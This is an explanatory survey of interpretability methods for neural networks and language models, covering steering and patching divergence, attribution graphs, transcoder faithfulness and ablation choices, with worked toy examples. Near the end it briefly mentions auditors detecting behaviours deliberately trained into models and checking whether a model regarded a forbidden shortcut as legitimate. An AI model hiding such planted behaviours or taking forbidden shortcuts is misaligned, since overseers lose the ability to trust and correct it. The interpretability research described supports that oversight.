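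The theorem supports the case against steering less than it seems to, because it applies equally to a change far too small to affect the output. Even that change would almost surely produce a state that no prompt produces exactly. If that is all "unnatural" means, almost every added vector is unnatural, so the argument depends on what the later layers do with such a state.

### A right answer from a silent unit

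Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an intervention can succeed in the wrong way. The network takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score s is the sum of the three outputs. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural inputs.

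A researcher wants to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the difference between the class averages. The average A vector is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] and the average B vector is [0, 0, 1, 0.5], so the mean-difference vector is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

| Input | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
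| B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. In case 1, the weighted sum in unit 1 is 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the unit outputs zero, and unit 2 receives exactly zero. The whole score comes from unit 3, where 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. But unit 3 outputs zero on all four natural inputs, so the original network never uses it to recognise class A.

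In case 2, the sum in unit 3 is −0.5, so the unit stays inactive. Unit 1 gets 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the score comes from this unit, which the network also uses on a natural A input. The patched vector is unnatural here too, since neither class contains it, but it activates no new unit.

A researcher who looked only at the outputs could not tell the two cases apart. The success rate is 100%, and the patched scores, 0.5 and 0.25, are the same two scores the network gives to real class A inputs.

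To check whether divergence caused an effect, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched vector to the nearest point in the convex hull of the class A vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In case 1, this point is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. Unit 3 is inactive there and the score drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. However, the patched vector in case 2 has the same nearest point, so the check also removes the success that came through an ordinary unit. This happens because the point is the average of the two A vectors, and this network doesn't classify that average as A. A convex hull can contain unnatural states, so moving a vector into it doesn't reliably separate the two cases.

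Mean-difference patching creates new values, such as the −0.5 in case 1, but copying natural values can have a similar result. In another of their examples, the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

determines the decision. On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal and cancel out, so the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. The target is [1, 1, 1, 1], with y = 1, and the source is [3, 3, −1, −1], with y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives [1, 3, 1, 1], and y becomes −1. The patched network now makes the source's decision, as if h₂ carried it. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks. Still, the example separates two claims that a patch can easily confuse: that the output is sensitive to h₂, which is true, and that h₂ is what ordinarily decides it, which is false.

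### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some unnatural states don't matter. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. Such vectors form the null-space of W. In a talk on their work, Grant and colleagues use the example of a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the input doesn't change the result, because 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0.

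They extend this idea to whatever later computation ψ the researcher wants to explain. A change v is in the behavioural null-space if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every natural state h

For example, if a neuron's input to a ReLU is negative, making it more negative changes nothing later in the network. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless for many claims about ψ as a whole. It may not be harmless for claims about the steps inside ψ. In the matrix example, the sums stay at zero but the individual products in them change.

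A second kind of harmless divergence can arise when two variables vary together. Suppose a network uses only the sign of variable b, and b is 3 when variable a is high and 1 when a is low. Swapping b between two runs can produce a high a with b = 1, which never occurs naturally. But b is still positive, so the network behaves as before. This unnatural state is a fair test of the claim that the sign of b matters.

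*Pernicious* divergence activates a hidden pathway, which Grant and colleagues define as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. Unit 3 in the toy network is an example. Pernicious divergence can produce the same output as a genuine success, so a higher success rate does not guard against it.

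The definition doesn't fully settle what counts as the same pathway. In case 2 of the toy network, unit 1 is an ordinary unit, but it fires only because the fourth number, 0.5, is left over from class B. Without that, its weighted sum would be exactly zero. On the natural A input, the same unit fires because h₁ is 1. Case 2 can still support the claim that unit 1 can produce answer A, but not a claim about which inputs normally make it do so.

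### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An intervention can also have no effect on behaviour in the contexts a researcher tests but change it in others. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant* behavioural change.

They illustrate it by extending the toy network with a fourth value that the surrounding context supplies, v₄, and a final layer that chooses between three classes. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the outputs of the three units, the scores are:

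A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + v₄ − 1

The network chooses the letter with the highest score, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. After the case 1 patch, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are inactive. A and B both score 0.25, and C scores v₄ − 0.5. As long as v₄ is below 0.75, the network chooses A and the patch appears to do what the researcher intended. Once v₄ passes 0.75, the same patch makes the network choose C.

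The context alone would not have made C win. On natural inputs, u₃ is zero, so C scores v₄ − 1 and can't win until v₄ exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give the looser bound of 1.) If v₄ is 0.9, for example, the original network never chooses C, but the patched one does. The case 2 patch avoids this problem because it leaves unit 3 inactive.

A researcher would have to test all possible contexts to rule out every dormant change, which is infeasible for a language model. Grant and colleagues instead recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and test whether an intervention's effect depends on the context. Zhu (2026) follows this advice in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a study of language models made by adding together the weight changes from separate training runs. The main edits moved activations by 1.5 to 14% of their length, and by at most 0.6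 of the usual variation between prompts. Zhu labels stronger edits as unnatural and claims only to have measured the response to an intervention, not a natural mechanism.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

A patch can mislead even without any hidden pathway, because of the interaction effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure, the gap between a component's effects in the two directions of patching. In a transformer, they argue, some interaction is to be expected. The residual stream carries information around every component, and the later layers combine what the component wrote with what went around it. If the later computation is smooth, they prove that

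|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · K

Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB is the change in everything that bypasses it. K is the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between the runs, or how fast its slope can change. When the patched value of each of six heads in GPT-2 small was moved gradually from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The bound only limits how large the interaction can be, so a large distance does not guarantee a large interaction.

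The measured effect of one Name Mover Head depended heavily on the run into which its output was copied. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied its clean output into the corrupted run, the logit difference rose by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. When they copied its corrupted output into the clean run, the logit difference fell by only 0.294, and the head ranked twelfth. The interaction was −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the first effect. Both measurements are correct, but neither gives the head's importance in the original network independent of its surroundings.

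The interaction can even reverse the direction of an effect. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary task contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Replacing the outputs of those heads with their values from corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads therefore push towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled. They help when the circuit is intact, since replacing them then lowered the logit difference by 1.44. A researcher who studied them only in the damaged network would wrongly conclude that they harm the intact network's performance on the task.

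This is the best evidence in this part of the debate, because it comes from a trained language model rather than a network built to illustrate a point. But finding it required interventions, and the measurement that starts from the intact circuit is the more relevant one. The evidence favours small changes to the original network over large ones, but it doesn't show that researchers should stop changing the network.

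Small changes can also hide heads that researchers want to find. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the interaction nearly disappears. But the circuit's four Induction Heads help the network detect that a name is repeated, and with swapped names both prompts contain a repeated name. None of the four ranks among the top 26. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, one of these heads ranks second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report interactions as information about how components work together, instead of trying to eliminate them.

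Tests on artificial networks may give false reassurance. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know the right circuit. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. A method could do well on these 99 without being tested on how it handles interaction.

### How far the objection reaches

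Grant and colleagues argue that whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make, and they don't conclude that interventions are useless. They distinguish claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. The case 1 patch supports the first claim because unit 3 can produce answer A. It doesn't support the second, because the network never uses unit 3 on natural inputs. The first claim may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but explaining the model's ordinary behaviour requires the second.

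For the same reason, divergence alone doesn't refute a published result. Grant and colleagues say their measurements don't imply that the methods they tested are invalid or that the original papers were wrong. They demonstrated divergence in real language models, but their examples of hidden pathways and dormant changes are small networks with hand-chosen weights. It is still an open empirical question how often the unnatural states in real experiments activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

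They had no general method for answering it, but they offered an approximate procedure that isolates the unnatural part of a patched state, adds it to a range of natural states and checks whether the behaviour changes. The procedure only works if the null-space covers everything that the researcher considers harmless, and it can miss dormant changes. They also proposed a training loss that keeps intervened states closer to natural ones, but acknowledged that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway. Tests for hidden pathways now exist, and Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that common measures of distance at the patched site don't reliably identify the harmful cases.

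Some interventions can pass a stricter test than producing the right answer. Shih and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the model's activations but left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model then wrote the result of applying the next move to the flipped state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute with and not just a finished answer.

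They then steered the same kind of model with a vector made from averaged head outputs. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time in the first version of the task, an apparently comparable success, but at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions they had used to flip the bit. Shih and colleagues point out that later layers might still have converted the rest into the same internal state. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether this happened.

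## The case for explaining the network as it runs

Shih and colleagues could not tell from a steering vector's success whether the later layers had ended up in their usual state. Explaining an ordinary run avoids that problem, because the researcher records the activations the network produces as it processes a real prompt. This method also needs no replacement values, the choice of which changed the head rankings of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. And it can't activate hidden pathways, which are by definition inactive on natural inputs.

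A complete record of a run is a very long list of numbers, though. Observers need a way to pick out the part that explains the output, and most of the difficulties arise in doing this.

### Information flow routes

An early method for transformers comes from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. It relies on the residual stream being a sum, and splits each attention head's output further, into one vector per token that the head reads from, by treating the attention weights as constants. Suppose the vector at one point in the stream is y = z₁ + z₂ + … A contribution z counts as important if it lies close to the total:

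proximity(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z) = proximity(z) / sum of all the proximities

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In this invented example, three contributions add up to y = (4, 1), so ‖y‖ = 5.

| Contribution | Vector | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| z₂ | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| z₃ | (0, −1) | 6 | 0 | 0% |

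The method starts at the last layer's vector for the final token and keeps every contribution above a threshold, such as 4%. It then repeats this step for each vector those contributions came from, down to the input. The result is a small graph of the routes that carried most of the information. In the example, the method discards z₃, although y would have been (4, 2) without it. The formula can therefore miss a component whose function is to suppress something.

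On the John and Mary sentences, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found by patching. A few other heads were on nearly every route but not in the patching circuit. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference from sentences with three unrelated names. The extra heads do general work that both kinds of sentence need, so patching between the two can't reveal it.

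In another task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had patched from prompts in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads involved were just as important on those prompts, probably because the model still has to find a number above 01. Their importance fell only when the year ended in 00. So a patching result can depend on a seemingly harmless detail of the contrast prompt. Finding the routes requires no contrast prompt and is faster. For 50 sentences, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching.

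### Attribution graphs

Information flow routes treat each MLP as a single block. To look inside one, a researcher has to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things and with a nonlinear step that makes it hard to divide the output among its causes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this at Anthropic by training a more readable substitute for the MLPs. Their method has six steps:

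1. *Train the substitute.* A cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs from a large set of features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training penalises active features, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. *Build the replacement model.* The transcoder takes the place of the MLPs, while the attention heads stay as they are.
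3. *Correct it for one prompt.* The researchers run the original network on the prompt and record how far the transcoder misses each MLP's output. They add these differences back as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.
4. *Draw the graph.* With those values frozen, the input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier features s, Σ a(s) · w(s→t), where a is a feature's activation and w is the strength of the connection. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The error terms and the prompt's tokens get arrows too.
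5. *Prune it.* An algorithm keeps the features with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten of them and a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. *Check it in the original network.* The researchers change a group of features and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

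When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph had one path for the last digit (6 and 9 give a 5) and others for the approximate size of the sum. The paths came together at 95. The researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, which shut down the last-digit path but left the size paths mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the two kinds of path better than they support the detailed account of how each works.

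On its own prompt, the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original network. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't strong evidence for the graph. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Even if the transcoders always output zero, the outputs would match perfectly, because the error terms would contain the whole MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match fails on any other prompt, because the error terms are specific to one input.

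The graph also can't explain why the model attends to particular words, because the attention patterns are frozen. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is how the model picked out that word. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

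Their graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when it recognises a name, so part of the reason for an answer may be that these features were inactive. Explaining the network as it runs never activates a hidden pathway, but a record of what was active doesn't show which inactive parts mattered. The researchers had to find those by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

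### When the substitute works differently

An attribution graph directly explains the substitute network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this explanation holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Nobody knows how often a substitute reaches the right answer through a different computation from the original's, because nobody has a correct account of how a large language model works to compare it with. But several measurements provide some evidence.

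One measure is how often the replacement's outputs agree with the original model's when the error terms are left out. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched 98.7% of its top tokens. But two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so even perfect agreement would not show that the replacement works the same way as the original.

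*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can come to compute differently from the network it is trained to imitate. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder on the network's inputs and outputs, and made 5% of the inputs the same list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature for that particular list, because the penalty on active features is lower for one feature than for three. The original network has no such feature, so the explanation "it recognised this list" would be false.

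Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, tests this on a network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. According to a LessWrong post on the same work, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table, in which first-layer features detect whole combinations of inputs and write the final answer directly. But the original network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

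The cause is again the penalty, because letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to it, while activating a new feature later adds more. Something similar may happen in real models. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution from transcoders trained for single layers was spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, since the true circuit is unknown.

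In the comments, the post's author argued that an explanation can predict the right outputs on new inputs and still be unfaithful, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input. A commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters to them only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. I agree with the author if the aim is to explain how the network works, but the commenter's standard has the advantage of being testable.

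Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test by making the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. So a graph is more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

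*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of single-layer transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, and nearly all of it came from features that each copy one of the MLP's neurons. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

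Olah expects even a good transcoder to miss part of the Jacobian, because networks blur the Jacobian by spreading features over neurons that also serve other purposes. We therefore shouldn't read 0.3 as "70% wrong". The contrast between the two groups of features is harder to explain away. The features that don't copy neurons also tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which suggests that many of them reflect the transcoder more than the network.

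### Reading the original neurons

If the best part of a transcoder is a copy of the network's neurons, researchers could read the neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) does this with gradients, without training a substitute. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The paper also traces how the model answers two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state a city is in. Small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

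This is the most encouraging recent result for observation, because it removes the doubt about the substitute. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that although a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, its weaker ones are harder. They also looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. Using neurons may therefore mean accepting units that are harder to name in order to avoid ones that the network might not use.

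### Dictionaries on unfamiliar inputs

The features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder form a dictionary, a set of directions fitted to the activations from its training texts. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the inputs change. New kinds of text can make the network use different directions, and a dictionary can represent only the part of an activation that lies along its own directions. If a dictionary had a single direction and the new activations pointed 30° away from it, the dictionary would miss sin²(30°) = 25% of their squared length, and at 60° it would miss 75%.

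They define the faithfulness gap as

Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(dictionary)‖

where each Π is the matrix that projects a vector onto a set of main directions, either those of the new activations or those of the dictionary. They prove that the avoidable part of the loss lies between two multiples of Δ². In a small network where they could increase the shift gradually, the gap and the reconstruction error rose together.

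They then took dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B to more recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false statements. Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new activations and refits it, without changing which features are active or how strongly. To test faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and measured the fall in the answer's logit relative to its original value. For a GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts that induce false statements, this score rose from 0.737 to 0.963 after the repair. On a prompt where GPT-2 predicted "American", the top three features of the old dictionary together pointed away from nationality words (−0.55). After the repair, the same three features pointed towards them (+1.39). The network's run was the same in both cases, so an observer with the old dictionary would have drawn the wrong conclusion from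 a natural state.

The gap is not a complete measure of faithfulness. Rotation alone reduced it from 7.63 to 0, but the removal score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The benefit was also tiny in the largest model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B, where the score went from 0.789 to 0.794. Observational methods also face a version of the problem that Grant and colleagues raised about interventions. An intervention can put the network in a state it was not trained on, and an unfamiliar input can give the dictionary activations unlike those it was trained on. This makes the tools harder to use on strange behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a disguised request for malware, almost every node on the disguised words was an error term.

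### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether observational tools help someone predict what a model will do. Its pipeline, CHIVE, uses AI agents to spot odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users and edit the prompts until they find the cause. For example, the function randomNum(max, min) adds min to a random number below max, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

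Editing a prompt is a causal test that doesn't change the network's weights or overwrite its activations, so it can't create the unnatural internal states that worry Grant and colleagues. But it doesn't show which components inside the network are responsible for the effect.

From these experiments they made a prediction task. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

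- an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder with labelled features

None of the tools helped on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Across all the settings tested, they changed the AUC-ROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when agents from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

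The tools' outputs did influence the agents, sometimes leading them to the right answer and sometimes misleading them. The outputs nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but an agent could usually see both in the conversation already. It needed to know the link between them, and for edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that link in only 0.6% of cases.

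The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In these cases, the planted concept often appears in the activations even though it isn't mentioned in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with many other things the model also represents.

This is strong evidence against inferring causes from activations, and it concerns natural behaviour in unaltered models. It is less relevant to information flow routes and attribution graphs, which trace connections between components and were not included in the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding causes may require the access to weights or circuits that such methods have. They also had to bar the agents from intervening, since an intervention could have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents were supposed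 to predict. Anthropic uses similar tools on questions whose answers nobody can check directly, such as whether a model regarded a forbidden shortcut as legitimate. In their summary for the company's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on activation readings as only suggestive.

### From a large contribution to a needed one

The main objection to all these methods is that a component can make a large contribution without being necessary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, either of two heads can supply the answer, so an observer would see two large contributions even though the network could do without either head. The reverse also happens. In the example above, z₃ changed the result but got a score of zero. People who ask why a network gave an answer often want to know what it would have done if one part had been missing.

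Defenders reply that researchers can use observation to find a candidate explanation and then confirm it with a few interventions. A cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features, too many to test one by one, and a pruned graph reduces them to a few dozen or a few hundred. The candidates are also better than guesses. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original network, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In a transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked out the features that match a known set of 28 neurons for addition. Ablating their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

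Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers need tools to come up with hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But these causes, such as a wrong answer memorised in training, can be stated in ordinary language. Nobody could guess from a description of arithmetic errors which 28 neurons do the adding, so observation seems most useful for finding *where* in the network something happens.

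A graph is also less likely to pass an intervention test by luck if the test checks intermediate features as well as the answer. The graph for 36 + 59 predicted which intermediate features would turn off and which would stay active, and a hidden pathway would have had to reproduce that whole pattern. Even so, confirming the graph by intervention brings back the problem that observation was supposed to avoid. To suppress a feature, Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to the negative of its original value, although their features never go below zero on any input. They also tried intervening on different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect.

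## The case for making the change normal for the network

An intervention can avoid impossible values, such as the negative ones Ameisen and colleagues used to suppress features. Some researchers hold that an intervention is good evidence as long as the state it creates is normal for the network, so that the later layers respond as they learned to in training. A researcher can aim for this by choosing replacement values that the network already handles well, or by training the network until it can handle the replacements.

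### Resampling and causal scrubbing

Unlike zero and mean ablation, resample ablation always inserts a value that the component produced on some input. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, uses such values to test a whole explanation. For example, the explanation might be that the only relevant information part R of a language model holds in the price task is whether the price is below the upper bound.

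1. The researcher takes a prompt that asks if $8 lies between $2 and $15. The price is below the upper bound.
2. They pick a random prompt in which the price is also below its upper bound, such as $30 between $20 and $70.
3. They copy R from the second run into the first. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, they copy values from any prompt at all.
4. They repeat this over many prompts and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

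Scrubbing keeps the variable the same and changes everything that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well as before. Scrubbing can therefore expose information in R that the explanation missed. An interchange intervention instead tests whether changing the variable changes the answer with it.

Causal scrubbing, like other patches, may combine copied values in unnatural ways, and Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that create divergent states on purpose. Performance can therefore drop because the explanation is incomplete, or only because the unnatural combination disrupted the network.

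### The least harmful replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the later layers needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the later layers treat the input as a different one or receive contradictory signals that never occurred in training. Someone who ablates a component to measure its importance wants to measure only the effect of deletion.

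Spoofing can distort the result, as in this invented example. A component's output, a, is 0 on three quarters of inputs and 4 on the rest, and later layers add a(4 − a) to the score. That term is 0 for both values, so the component doesn't affect the score on any ordinary run. But mean ablation sets a to its mean, 1, which adds 1 × (4 − 1) = 3 to every score, entirely because of spoofing.

Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

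a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X; A = a), M(X) ) ]

X is an input from the task, and M(X) is the original network's prediction. M(X; A = a) is its prediction when component A always outputs a. L measures how much the two predictions differ, and E averages over inputs. In the example, a* is 0 or 4, and the component correctly gets an importance of zero. In a real network, Li and Janson look for a* by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

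Neither a constant nor a value resampled from an unrelated input contains information about the particular input, so either one deletes that information completely. None of the usual methods can do less damage than a*, because the average damage from several values can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage that zero, mean or resample ablation does must therefore come from spoofing.

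On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, spoofing accounted for most of the damage. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Resample ablation thus did more spurious damage than mean ablation. It inserts only values that the component really produces, but those values can still be wrong for the current input.

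Wang and colleagues' hand-found circuit also compares better with other circuits under optimal ablation. When Li and Janson used other kinds of ablation on everything outside the circuit, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. The hand-found circuit probably scored badly under the other ablations in part because they put disruptive values in the rest of the network.

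The method also gave sharper results in a search for the layers where GPT-2-XL recalls facts. Earlier researchers had obscured the subject of sentences like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with random noise, then restored parts of the clean run to see which brought back the answer. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimised constant instead. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

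But a value that does little damage may still put the network in an abnormal state. The formula doesn't restrict a* to values that the component produces, so the search might find an unusual value that helps through a hidden pathway. Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value may convey something to the later layers. And if a* does no damage, the network *can* do the task without the component's information, but it might still ordinarily use that information.

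### Checking and correcting the state

Researchers can also keep their usual intervention and check whether the resulting activations are normal for the network. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a Gemma 3 model that states how confident it is in an answer. After steering, patching or adding noise, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the clean ones and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Among natural activations at the same position, the middle 90% of pairs had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The changes in length were within the normal range, but the reported bound of 0.99 allows larger changes in direction than those between most natural pairs.

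In a more informative control from the same study, intervening one token later moved the activations about as far but didn't have the same effect on the stated confidence. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, although a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates this kind of check. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's natural activations, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

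D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where natural activations vary little. The library flags any activation with D above 2 and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. Both rules are rough. In a 64-dimensional normal distribution, a typical natural activation has a D of about 8, so the default threshold only makes sense for very small components or after rescaling. A large effect from an unusual state can also come from an ordinary unit, as in case 2 of Grant and colleagues' toy network.

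Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to repair unusual states. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. During training, they mixed each activation z with random noise n in varying proportions:

z(t) = (1 − t) · z + t · n

The diffusion model learned to predict the direction from the activation to the noise. Following its predictions backwards in small steps turns noise into realistic activations. To repair a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it half and half with noise, then remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the unusual details, and the diffusion model fills in typical ones while keeping much of the content.

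The generated activations were fairly realistic. The distance between a set generated from pure noise and a set of real activations from Llama-8B was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. When Luo and colleagues steered the model with autoencoder features or vectors for personality traits, the repair made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept, with a language model judging both fluency and strength. Training the diffusion model with more compute improved steering towards positive sentiment in a smaller Llama model.

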